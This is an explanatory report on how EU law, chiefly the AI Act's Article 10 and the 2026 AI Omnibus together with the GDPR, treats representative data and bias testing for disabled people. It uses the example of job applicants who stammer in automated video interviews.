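# Disability and the legal duty to use representative data in AI

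## What do disability, representative data and bias mean in this debate?

Data is representative when its make-up matches, in the respects that matter, that of the people a system will be used on. The European Union's AI Act requires such data for high-risk systems, which are those under its strictest duties, such as AI used in recruitment, education or access to benefits. A recital to the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for datasets that are "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible free of errors". Developers must also examine the data for bias. Lawmakers hope these rules will prevent systems from working well for most people and badly for some. The rules are hard to apply to disabled people because their conditions differ greatly, any one dataset may include very few people with a given condition,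 and many have good reasons not to disclose theirs.

### A recorded interview

A woman who stammers (American sources write "stutters") might apply for a job through an automated video interview. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how these interviews usually run. The applicant logs in to a platform and answers a fixed set of questions, with a short time to prepare and a strict time limit on each recording. Software measures her face (eye contact, for example), her voice (pitch, for example) and her words. It then uses data about earlier successful candidates to estimate qualities such as engagement or excitement.

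Her stammer can affect the result at several points. A block, in which speech stops for a moment, uses up recording time. Repeated sounds change the voice measurements. The transcript may also be wrong. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) tested OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on 2,621 podcast clips. Version 3 of the model had a word error rate of about 23% on fluent clips and 41–42% on stammered ones, and did worst where speakers repeated a sound. The clips last only three seconds, which gives the model little context and raises all the rates, so the gap between fluent and stammered speech is more informative than the rates themselves. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 models on a different set of stammered recordings. The same version of Whisper had an error rate of about 16%, and the best model just under 14%. The study had no fluent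 speech for comparison.

An inaccurate transcript does not necessarily lead to a bad score. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied two sets of mock video interviews, one of 1,014 and one of 414. Commercial speech recognition was less accurate for some language, race and sex groups than for others, but the errors made no meaningful difference to the automated interview scores. The study did not group speakers by disability, and a stammer may disrupt a transcript in ways that an accent does not.

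Kameswaran and colleagues spoke to 19 disabled people, several of whom thought that a tool scoring vocal cues would mark down someone with a speech impairment but not affect a wheelchair user. Only nine of the 19 had taken an interview that used such a tool, and the study collected participants' views and experiences, not their scores.

### How a model learns, and from whom

The interview tool is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers fit to examples called training data. They compare versions and choose settings using separate validation data. Finally, they use test data, which played no part in the earlier steps, to estimate how the model will perform in use. As *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains, test scores are a poor guide to real performance unless the test set resembles the people the system will be used on. In *Underrepresentation,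 Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) split most of their datasets into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. They used a 70-15-15 split for one collection of skin images so that the test set would include enough images of dark skin.

Examples usually come with labels, the answers the model is meant to learn, and these can be wrong. Sridhar, who stammers, corrected the labels on 653 clips, over a quarter of his and Wu's sample, mostly because earlier annotators had confused stammering with ordinary hesitation.

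Training normally lowers a model's average error over all the examples, so common cases influence the model more than rare ones. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) gives a formula for this effect in the context of medicine. If π is the share of rare cases in the data, then at each training step they contribute at most π/(1 − π) times as much as the common cases to the change in the model's parameters. Stammering affects about 1% of people. If 1% of the recordings in a dataset are stammered, they contribute at most 1/99 as much as the fluent recordings.

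The formula is simplified because it assumes that a single rare case influences the model no more than a single common one. A case that the model gets badly wrong can have much more influence. A large model may also have the capacity to fit the rare cases as well as the common ones, but fitting them in training does not guarantee good results on new cases. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) examines neural networks that do well on minority examples in training but poorly on new ones in testing. It attributes this gap to a small set of neurons that memorised the training examples without learning anything that applied to new ones.

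### What a sample can represent

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, count "representative" among the "suitcase words" of statistics, which carry several meanings. Three of those meanings matter here. A sample is proportional if each group makes up the same share of the sample as of the population. It covers the population if it includes some minimum number of every relevant kind of case. It is sufficient if it has enough data for the system to reach a given accuracy in each group.

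Suppose 100 of every 10,000 applicants stammer, stammering takes five forms, and the developer can afford 1,000 recordings. The developer wants the system to get at least 90% of words right both for applicants who stammer and for those who don't. The figures below are invented.

| Sample | Fluent recordings | Stammered recordings | Forms of stammer present | Words right, fluent | Words right, stammered |
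|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 10 | 3 of 5 | 95% | 60% |
| B | 800 | 200 | 5 of 5 | 94% | 80% |
| C | 500 | 500 | 5 of 5 | 92% | 91% |

Sample A is exactly proportional, yet two forms of stammer are missing from it and the tool misses its target by a wide margin. This failure is not visible in the average, because the tool gets 94.65% of words right across all applicants. Sample B includes every form but is still not sufficient. Sample C is sufficient, although people who stammer make up half of it, fifty times their share of the applicants. A proportional sample of 50,000 would contain the same 500 stammered recordings, but the developer would have to pay for 49,000 more fluent ones, which would dominate the average error in training.

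Coverage also depends on the minimum someone sets. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives the example of a medical dataset that fails because it has 150 moderate cases and needs 200 at each level of severity. It would have passed with a threshold of 100. Sufficiency is a different problem because developers can check it only by testing, and they first have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Toyin and colleagues compared each model's output with two transcripts, one that kept the stammer and one that gave only the intended words. The model that ranked first on the transcript with the stammer ranked fifth on the other. An employer would probably want only the intended words, while a speech therapist would probably want the stammer kept.

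A similar tension between the senses of "representative" appears in real data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trained models to predict income from Californian census records, in which Native Americans make up 0.9% of people. They compared a proportional sample with a coverage sample of the same size that favoured unusual records. The coverage sample reduced a measure of how far predictions differed by group from 0.24 to 0.16, but raised the overall error from 0.79 to 0.83. A second method of sampling for coverage reduced the difference only to 0.21. Two developers could therefore each call their data representative and build systems that differ in how they treat a small group. The experiment does not show that coverage served Native Americans better in every respect, because smaller differences between groups in predicted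 income do not necessarily mean more accurate predictions for Native Americans.

### Impairment and barriers

So far this report has treated "people who stammer" as a simple group that can be counted. The law most relevant to disability, the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), makes that harder because it distinguishes impairment from disability. The convention binds the EU and its member states. An impairment is a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory condition. Disability arises when an impairment meets barriers, in a person's surroundings or in other people's attitudes, that hinder them from taking part in society. In *The Limits of Representation* (2026), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Philippa Duell-Piening concludes from this that data on disability will vary with context, and that health data, the usual substitute, capture only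 the impairment.

The older medical account places disability in the person, as a defect to diagnose and treat. Traces of it are common in technical work. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), which proposes a speech recognition system for people who stammer, introduces stammering as a "multifaceted fluency disorder" and lists better fluency among the aims of therapy. It also calls for the technology to change, so one paper can draw on both accounts. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026), in *Unheard in the Digital Age*, follow the disability scholar Dan Goodley in objecting that people too often locate disability in the individual when the problem is systems that refuse to accommodate difference.

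In *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business imagines an applicant whose stammer takes her fifteen seconds over the time limit for a video answer, so the algorithm rejects her. On the medical account, she was rejected because of her stammer. On the CRPD's account, the time limit is part of the explanation, and without it she might not have been rejected. If a developer labels her recording "stammered", the label leaves out the time limit.

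Even the label on a recording is uncertain. Many people who stammer avoid words they expect to block on, and *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that someone who does this consistently can sound fluent. Her recording would then be labelled as fluent speech, and the data would not show the effort of switching words or that her answer was perhaps less exact as a result.

One remedy in disability law is reasonable accommodation, a change that an employer, school or other body makes so that a particular disabled person can take part equally, unless the change would be a disproportionate burden. UK law calls this a "reasonable adjustment". For this applicant, it could be a longer time limit or an interview with a human.

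### Three senses of bias and three assumptions

"Bias" is as overloaded a word as "representative". Duell-Piening finds at least three uses of it in writing on AI:

- inaccurate or discriminatory outputs that disadvantage marginalised people, as when the interview tool garbles an applicant's answer and marks her down for it;
- outputs that stereotype or stigmatise a group;
- the tendency of human operators to favour a computer's recommendation, as when a recruiter trusts a low score without watching the recording.

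Sridhar and Wu found that Whisper transcribed some stammered sounds as "oink oink oink", a crude case of stigmatising output. Duell-Piening argues that calls for more representative data mainly address inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. From here on, "bias" means such outputs unless the text says otherwise. No improvement in the training data would stop a recruiter from deferring to an AI tool's score, and that deference could even grow as the tool gained a reputation for accuracy.

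She then questions three assumptions behind the call for more data. One is that more disability data can correct bias. She suggests that disability may be hard to sort and aggregate in the way AI systems require, even if the present shortage of data were fixed. Subgroups are small, and their members differ greatly from one another. She also cites a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the training data include them.

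She also doubts that institutions can keep the data safe. Researchers have shown that people can sometimes extract or infer personal data from a trained model, and rare information may be at greater risk. A few linked facts, such as migration background, sexual orientation and a health condition, may be enough to identify someone even after a developer has removed the names.

The remaining assumption is that developers can gather representative data without violating human rights. Disabled people have legitimate reasons to withhold information about themselves, and the CRPD protects their freedom to make their own choices. It may therefore be possible to include everyone in a dataset only by pressuring some people, for instance by making them disclose unnecessary details to use an essential service.

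The assumptions are connected because a developer who wants to justify collecting sensitive data has to show that the data are necessary, and Duell-Piening argues that this is harder if the data cannot cure the bias. Much of her case therefore depends on how much adding data reduces bias, an empirical question on which her post contains no experiment. She also notes that the committee that monitors the CRPD has mostly championed collecting disability data to expose discrimination, which complicates her position.

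### The case for collecting the data

Those who want more data point to the failures of systems built without it. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić attribute the poor performance of speech recognition on stammered speech largely to training on fluent, standardised speech. They call for training on more diverse voices and for designing systems with the people concerned. Leaving disability out of the data offers little protection, because a model can still detect signs of it in pauses or in the length of an answer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports more generally that ignoring sensitive attributes has not worked against bias, and that the field therefore sees legal limits on data as a hurdle to fairness. It also reports the criticism that the word "sufficiently" weakens developers' obligations to under-represented groups.

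Bias can also be hard to prove. Binns and Kirkham (2021) note in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that under UK law a claimant may use statistics to show indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. Statistics are not compulsory, but an applicant rejected by a tool sees only her own result and may not know that a tool scored her. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf employee of the software company Intuit, who had sought promotion through a video interview on the HireVue platform. According to HR Dive, the complaint alleges that the platform performs worse for deaf and non-white speakers, and that she had asked for human captioning. Intuit denies the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit used no AI assessment in that hiring process, as ASE, an employers'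 association, reports in *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*.

Researchers also need data to report that they found no bias. Hickman and colleagues could report that transcription errors had not distorted their interview scores by language, race or sex because they knew which group each interviewee belonged to. To run the same check for stammering, a researcher would need recordings from people willing to say that they stammer.

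## What do EU rules require of data about disabled people?

The AI Act's main rules on data are in Article 10. They apply to the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it or markets it under its own name. For a video interview tool, the provider is usually a software company. The employer that uses the tool is the deployer, which has fewer duties.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus delayed the data duties but barely changed them. It also allowed many more organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias.

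### What providers must do with their data

Paragraph 2 of the amended text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 10*, lists eight practices. Some are ordinary record-keeping, such as noting where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them, but others are directly relevant to disability.

Under point (d), providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A company that treats a steady speaking pace as a sign of engagement assumes that pace reflects engagement in everyone it records. Writing this assumption down makes the flaw easy to see, because a stuttering block interrupts speech however engaged the speaker is. Article 10 sets no standard of evidence for these assumptions and does not require providers to publish them.

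Under point (f), providers must examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This duty covers disability, although Article 10 does not name disability, race, sex or any other protected characteristic. In employment, EU law expressly prohibits disability discrimination. EU discrimination law is more limited for systems that decide on benefits, so the reference to fundamental rights matters more there, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination based on disability.

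Under point (f), providers have to look in particular for cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if an interview tool marks down people who stammer, employers will hire fewer of them, and the next version of the tool will learn from a set of successful candidates that includes even fewer.

However, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data sets but prescribes no method. A provider could compare error rates for fluent and stammered speech, or simply review how it recruited its speakers. It also chooses which groups to consider, so a provider that never thinks of stammering might examine its data carefully by sex and age and find nothing wrong.

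Point (g) requires "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified. Mitigating a bias can mean reducing it without removing it, and Article 10 sets no limit on how much may remain. Point (h) requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to address them. This is somewhat circular, because whether a shortage of stammered recordings prevents compliance depends on how many the Act requires. Point (h) doesn't specify a remedy, so a provider could fill a gap with more recordings or stop selling the tool for uses that the data cannot support.

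### How representative is "sufficiently representative"?

Paragraph 3 contains the duty of representativeness. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be complete and contain no errors, "to the best extent possible". Grammatically, "to the best extent possible" softens the requirements on errors and completeness, while "sufficiently" softens the one on representativeness. The European Commission's summary above the article omits both qualifications and describes the data as representative and free of errors. The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

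Whether the invented samples in the previous section pass depends on what "sufficiently" means. If it means "close enough to the population", the proportional sample A passes, although it produced a tool that worked badly for people who stammer. If it means "enough for the system to work for the people it assesses", only sample C passes, and only because the developer had chosen a target of 90%. The second reading seems better, because paragraph 3 requires data to be judged "in view of the intended purpose", and a tool that cannot follow an applicant's answer does not serve the purpose of assessing her. But Article 10 sets no minimum accuracy, so even on this reading the provider largely chooses its own threshold.

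Data sets must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, "where applicable", for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. "Appropriate statistical properties" could mean a group's share of the data, the number of its members in the data or the range of cases among them, and Article 10 does not rank these.

It is hard to read "where applicable" as letting providers ignore disability unless they built the system for disabled people in particular. The phrase makes good sense as an exemption for high-risk systems that do not assess people at all, such as some that help to run a water supply, but a recruitment tool always assesses people. Article 10 does not specify how finely a provider must divide those people into groups. For example, a provider could treat disabled applicants as one group, separate out those who stammer, or divide them further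 by the form of their stammer.

A provider might also try to avoid the problem by stating that its tool is unsuitable for people with speech impairments. These people would then arguably fall outside the group the tool is meant to be used on, and the employer would have to offer them another kind of interview. An authority probably should not accept this argument from a company that sells its tool for screening all applicants.

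Paragraph 3 also lets a provider meet the requirements through a combination of data sets, so it can add a specialist collection of stammered speech to a general one. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the setting in which the system will operate, including its "behavioural or functional" features. For example, recordings made without a time limit may be a poor guide to how people speak in timed interviews. Paragraph 4 therefore partly accommodates the CRPD's idea that disability results from barriers as well as impairments.

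Some high-risk systems do not learn from data, such as one that assesses benefit claims using rules written by experts. For these systems, paragraph 6 applies the data requirements only to the data used to test them.

### When is information about disability health data?

A provider that wants to know how well its tool works for people who stammer has to know which speakers stammer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, therefore applies. It prohibits processing special categories of personal data, the kinds it protects most strictly, unless an exception applies.

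The GDPR's list of special categories includes "data concerning health" but does not name disability. The GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status, and one of its recitals gives disability as an example. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, compares the list with the six characteristics that EU discrimination directives protect. Both cover disability (as health data), religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not special categories, so a provider can test for bias against women or older people without an exception for special categories.

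Disability and health data overlap only partly, because disability in the CRPD's sense also depends on barriers. A diagnosis is health data, and so is the label "stammers" on an identifiable person's recording. A note that an applicant asked for extra time is less direct, but someone may be able to infer an impairment from it. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian declarations of interests (C-184/20), the Court of Justice of the EU held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can also fall into a special category, so such a note should usually have the same protection. A provider can, however, record the interview's time limit without learning anything about anyone's health.

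It is harder to say whether an unlabelled recording of someone who stammers is health data. A listener may hear the stammer, but if that alone made the recording health data, almost any large collection of speech would contain some. If a provider searches the collection and labels the people who stammer, it is much clearer that the provider is processing health data.

Leaving disability out of the data would avoid the GDPR's prohibition but would also make bias difficult to find. In Van Bekkum's example, based on a real audit in the Netherlands, a government body looks for fraud in student grants using each student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Any of these factors, alone or combined, could act as a proxy for ethnicity. To check, the body needs to know some students' ethnicity so that it can calculate correlations or see whether the factors predict it. The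 interview company would likewise need data on disability to check whether the length of an answer acts as a proxy for it.

The GDPR has an exception for explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. For instance, a job applicant may worry that refusing will count against her. Another exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. In early 2025, van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided this basis for correcting bias in AI, but the AI Act now does.

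### Who may use sensitive data to look for bias?

The original Act contained this permission in Article 10(5), and only for providers of high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a similar permission in Article 4a. Under Article 4a(1), a provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet all six of these conditions, as well as the GDPR's other rules:

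- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- (b) technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes);
- (c) only authorised people with duties of confidentiality can see the data, under strict controls and with a record of access;
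- (d) no other party receives the data or has access to them;
- (e) the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- (f) the provider's processing records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions protect the people in the data, but together they make the permission least useful for small groups, whose recordings are scarcest. Condition (a) requires the interview company to consider artificial stammered speech before collecting real recordings, but the company may need real recordings to test whether the artificial ones are good enough. Condition (d) apparently prevents companies that each hold a few stammered recordings from pooling them, even if none has enough alone. It also seems to stop an employer from passing labelled recordings to the company that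 could correct the tool. Condition (e) makes it harder to check a later version of the tool against the same speakers, because the company should by then have deleted their data.

Article 4a permits organisations to process data about disability, but it gives no one a right to demand information. An applicant can still decline to provide any.

Paragraph 2 extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They too must meet the six conditions and a test of strict necessity. The bias they are looking for must be the kind that Article 10(2)(f) describes.

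The extension could matter for people who stammer because many of the errors may start in a component, such as a general speech recognition model like Whisper that an interview company might build its tool on. The model's developer can now use health data to test it on stammered speech, even if the model is not itself a high-risk system. Employers can also check how the finished tool treats their own applicants.

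But paragraph 2 states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias or correct it. The developer of the speech model may therefore decide not to test, and so may the employer, unless another law requires it. The interview company still has its own duty under Article 10, but may have trouble getting help with it. Suppliers of components must normally agree in writing to give a high-risk provider the information and access it needs, but Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models.

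Deployers have one data duty of their own. Under Article 26(4), if they control a high-risk system's input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that uploads a batch of past staff records can apply this duty, but it makes little sense for a single interview, where the input is one applicant's recording and represents only her.

### May a provider collect data only to show that its data are representative?

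Article 4a(1) refers to Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which cover examining the data for bias and dealing with what the provider finds. It does not refer to Article 10(3), which contains the duty of representativeness, or to Article 10(2)(h), on data gaps. The interview company might want to show an authority that 1% of its speakers stammer, without planning to compare results for stammered and fluent speech. To count those speakers, it would have to ask people whether they stammer or label their recordings.

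The wording of Article 4a probably does not allow a provider to keep a register of people's impairments to prove what a data set contains. The legislators singled out two points of Article 10 and described the permission as exceptional. Condition (f) requires reasons connected with detecting and correcting bias, and condition (e) links deletion to when the provider has corrected that bias.

There is a reasonable argument the other way. A shortage of stammered recordings can cause bias, so counting them may be part of the examination that Article 10(2)(f) requires. Point (g) covers preventing bias as well as correcting it, and prevention is hard without knowing who is missing from the data. Article 10(1) also lists Article 4a(1) with paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 among its quality criteria, which suggests that the legislators saw them as belonging together. This last point is weak, since the cross-reference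 may mean only that providers must respect the safeguards.

The two arguments are compatible if whether Article 4a applies depends on the provider's purpose. Article 4a would then cover a company that labels stammered recordings to compare error rates or to correct a gap it has found. That company could also report the total as evidence that its data is representative, and keep the figure after deleting the labels, as long as the figure identifies no one. A company that wants only the total would not be covered and would need another basis in the GDPR.

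Explicit consent may work better for recording sample interviews than in a real job application. A company can pay people who stammer to record them, and those who decline don't lose a job. The company could also use public statistics, but these may describe the wrong people. In the Dutch case, van Bekkum notes, figures on ethnicity by postal code covered the general population and were probably a poor guide to the ethnicity of students with grants. National disability statistics have the same weakness as a guide to job applicants. A provider can therefore have a duty to make its data representative of disabled people without a clear right to check whether it is.

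### Why did the EU change the rules, and when do they apply?

The legislators explained the wider permission in recital 9 of the AI Omnibus. They described detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is the wording the GDPR's exception requires. They added that deployers' actions can cause bias and that bias can occur in systems outside the high-risk category. Their example was software that scores applications for public permits or licences and could shut some groups out of public services. The Commission's proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, had the more practical aim of making it easier to comply with data protection law. EU data protection authorities wanted the scope of the permission "clearly circumscribed", according to the National Law Review.

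Moving the permission from Article 10 to Article 4a also changed when it applies. The high-risk duties, including Article 10, are in Chapter III of the Act, and the AI Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 4a is in Chapter I, which already applies.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II, including most of the bans on certain AI practices |
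| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus, and with it Article 4a |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including Article 77 on access to documents |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

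For about 16 months, the interview company may use health data to look for bias but has no duty under Article 10 to do so. The legislators intended this to give providers time to prepare.

The duties may also apply later than the table suggests. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. If a company launches an interview tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without complying with Article 10.

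### Who will fill in the details?

Technical standards may settle much of what Article 10 leaves open. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the European Commission's request, which makes them harmonised standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it approves, cites it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that providers who follow the standard comply with the parts of the law it covers, which the Commission, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, calls a "presumption of conformity".

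The draft standard on data sets, prEN 18284, defines metrics and a method for assessing qualities such as representativeness and completeness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its companion on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from a model's design. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, says that the draft also covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, "according to their specification" of the system. This wording is worrying for disabled people if it means that a company can decide through its own specification which biases count. However, the draft's scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, and a company cannot use its specification to opt out of Article 10(2)(f).

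Neither standard is finished. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, listed both as under development in July. A working draft of the bias standard circulated in March, and the European Trade Union Confederation proposed additions during a five-week consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. DIN now lists an English draft of the bias standard dated November 2026.

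Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that standards bodies should be deciding these questions, because the Act hands difficult value judgements to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. If CEN and CENELEC make these judgements alone, they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so. If they seek consensus, they may never find it, because the interested parties disagree and methods for dealing with bias are unsettled. The standards could also end up too vague to help providers or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Davis and Schmidt admit that a better solution is hard to find within the EU's framework.

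If a standard on bias in recruitment software required at least 200 examples from each relevant group, someone would have to decide whether people who stammer are one group or five, and whether a condition too rare to supply 200 examples would be left out. Those choices would affect who can get through a job interview, so the standard could hardly avoid affecting workers' rights. However, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate those rights.

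The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of standards and that the public cannot see whom the experts work for. The Commission replied that seven of its officials observe the committee and that it will assess every finished standard against the law. In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, accepted that the Commission's review is meaningful, and suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

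The European Commission's review only partly answers Davis and Schmidt. In the same reply, the Commission said it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard followed the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements. A wide range of standards would match a requirement that data be only "sufficiently" representative.

### What else in the Act bears on disability?

Several other provisions matter, and some mention disability by name:

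- **Article 5** bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to disability, among other things, in a way that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans most systems that infer emotions from faces or voices at work and in education, which may rule out scoring an applicant's "excitement".
- **Article 9** requires providers of high-risk systems to consider, as part of risk management, whether a system is likely to harm children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.
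- **Article 13** requires instructions for use to describe, when appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups.
- **Article 16** requires high-risk systems to comply with EU accessibility law.
- **Article 27** requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, so most private employers are exempt.

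Unlike Article 10, Article 16 sets an accessibility duty that does not depend on the training data. An interview platform may have to work with a screen reader regardless of how many blind people appear in its data. But an accessible platform can still score a blind applicant unfairly, for example by marking her down for a lack of eye contact.

Disabled people will rarely see the records that providers keep under these rules. Article 77 gives access to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. These can include equality bodies, the national organisations that promote equal treatment and support victims of discrimination. Under the original text, such a body could request documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. Since the AI Omnibus, it must send its request to that regulator, which must get the documents from the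 provider or deployer if necessary and hand them over without undue delay.

The change adds an intermediary, and a slow regulator could delay a discrimination case. But an equality body no longer has to pursue a reluctant company under the AI Act, and the regulator now has an explicit duty to cooperate. Recital 36 also preserves any power the body has under other laws to go to the company directly. If the documents do not show whether there was an infringement, Article 77(3) still lets the body ask the regulator to organise a technical test of the system.

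Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but providers of recruitment tools do not have to produce most of the relevant documents until December 2027. From then on, an equality body investigating a rejected applicant's case could find out what the provider assumed about her speech and whether it had checked that its data included people like her.

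## Can disability be made into a category that a dataset represents?

The interview company has to decide who counts as disabled before it can check whether its recordings include enough disabled people. The EU has no harmonised definition apart from the one in the CRPD, according to the European Parliament briefing *Understanding EU policies for people with disabilities* (2021, updated November 2026). Courts, statistical offices, doctors and benefit agencies all use their own tests, and many people decide for themselves whether the word applies to them.

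### The test in EU employment law

In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice defined disability as a limitation that results from an impairment, hinders someone's working life and will probably last a long time. Spinoy, Waddington and Jacobs note in *Twenty-five Years of Protection Against Disability-based Discrimination in the EU* (2025) that many people criticised this definition. It followed the medical account by treating the impairment as the cause of the disadvantage.

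The Court of Justice of the European Union revised its definition of disability after the EU joined the CRPD. Two Danish workers had lost their jobs at short notice after periods of sick leave, and their union, HK Danmark, sued on their behalf. Under the new definition, described in the Court's press summary, *Judgment in Joined Cases C-335/11 and C-337/11* (2013), an illness, curable or not, can amount to a disability if it causes a long-term limitation which, "in interaction with various barriers", may hinder the person's full and effective participation in working life on an equal basis with others. The person doesn't have to be completely unable to work.

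A condition counts as a disability because of how it hinders someone, whatever caused it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014) concerned an obese childminder whom a Danish council had dismissed after about 15 years. The Court held that it does not matter whether someone contributed to their own disability. According to Judging the Charter, a website on EU fundamental rights cases, the Court also held that obesity is not a disability in itself but can be one if it hinders someone's working life.

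A later case, *HR Rail*, is harder to reconcile with labelling disability in a dataset. Waddington (2025), in *What Have We Learnt from the CJEU's Case Law on Disability Discrimination*, explains that a railway worker could not do the job he had been hired for because his pacemaker reacted to electromagnetic fields from the tracks. The Court counted him as disabled. Waddington adds that in many other jobs a person with a pacemaker would face no barrier and would not be disabled under the directive. A company that sells one interview tool to a railway and an insurer therefore could not give this man a single label that is correct for both.

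The test excludes people whose limitation is short-term. In practice, it may also exclude people without documents proving their disability. *Exploring the Definition of Disability and the Reasonable Accommodation Duty* (Waddington and Broderick, 2024) finds nothing in the Court's case law that requires an official assessment, but it lists Bulgaria, Greece and Ireland as requiring medical certification.

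Courts apply the legal test for disability to one person at a time, so it produces no official count. The nearest figure comes from the UK, where an impairment legally counts as a disability if it has a substantial adverse effect on normal daily activities and has lasted, or is likely to last, 12 months. Binns and Kirkham cite a 2018 estimate that about 18% of working-age people meet that definition.

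### How surveys count disabled people

Statistical offices need questions they can ask thousands of people in the same way. One common set comes from the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, an international body. It covers six activities: seeing (with glasses, if worn), hearing (with a hearing aid, if used), walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. For each activity, people answer that they have no difficulty, some difficulty or a lot of difficulty, or that they cannot do it at all.

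The Washington Group recommends counting people as disabled if they have at least "a lot of difficulty" with one activity, according to *The Washington Group Short Set of Questions on Functioning*, a page from Whaikaha, New Zealand's disability ministry. Eurostat's *Disability statistics* reports that 9.7% of people aged 16 or over in the EU met that threshold in 2022. If "some difficulty" were enough, the figure would be 37.0%.

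Someone who stammers might report "some difficulty" communicating and fall below the threshold. Someone with dyslexia might report no difficulty, because none of the questions is about reading. The questions also miss some people with mental health conditions, according to ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia. ESCWA's *The Washington Group Extended Set on Functioning* describes a longer version that adds questions on psychosocial functioning, pain, fatigue and use of the upper body.

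Moving the threshold for disability can change the official number of disabled people without any change in their health. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024) describes a recent dispute in the United States, where the Census Bureau wanted to replace its yes-or-no questions with graded ones and count only people who reported at least "a lot of difficulty". Disability experts and campaigners warned that this would cut the official count by nearly 40%, and the bureau abandoned the plan.

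The EU's main measure is a different question, the global activity limitation indicator (GALI), which covers people whose health problems have limited their usual activities for at least the past six months. In 2024, 17.2% of people aged 16 or over reported some limitation and 6.7% a severe one, a total of 23.9%. National figures ranged from 12.7% in Bulgaria to 41.2% in Latvia, according to EPR's *Nearly a Quarter of People Aged 16 and Over in the EU*.

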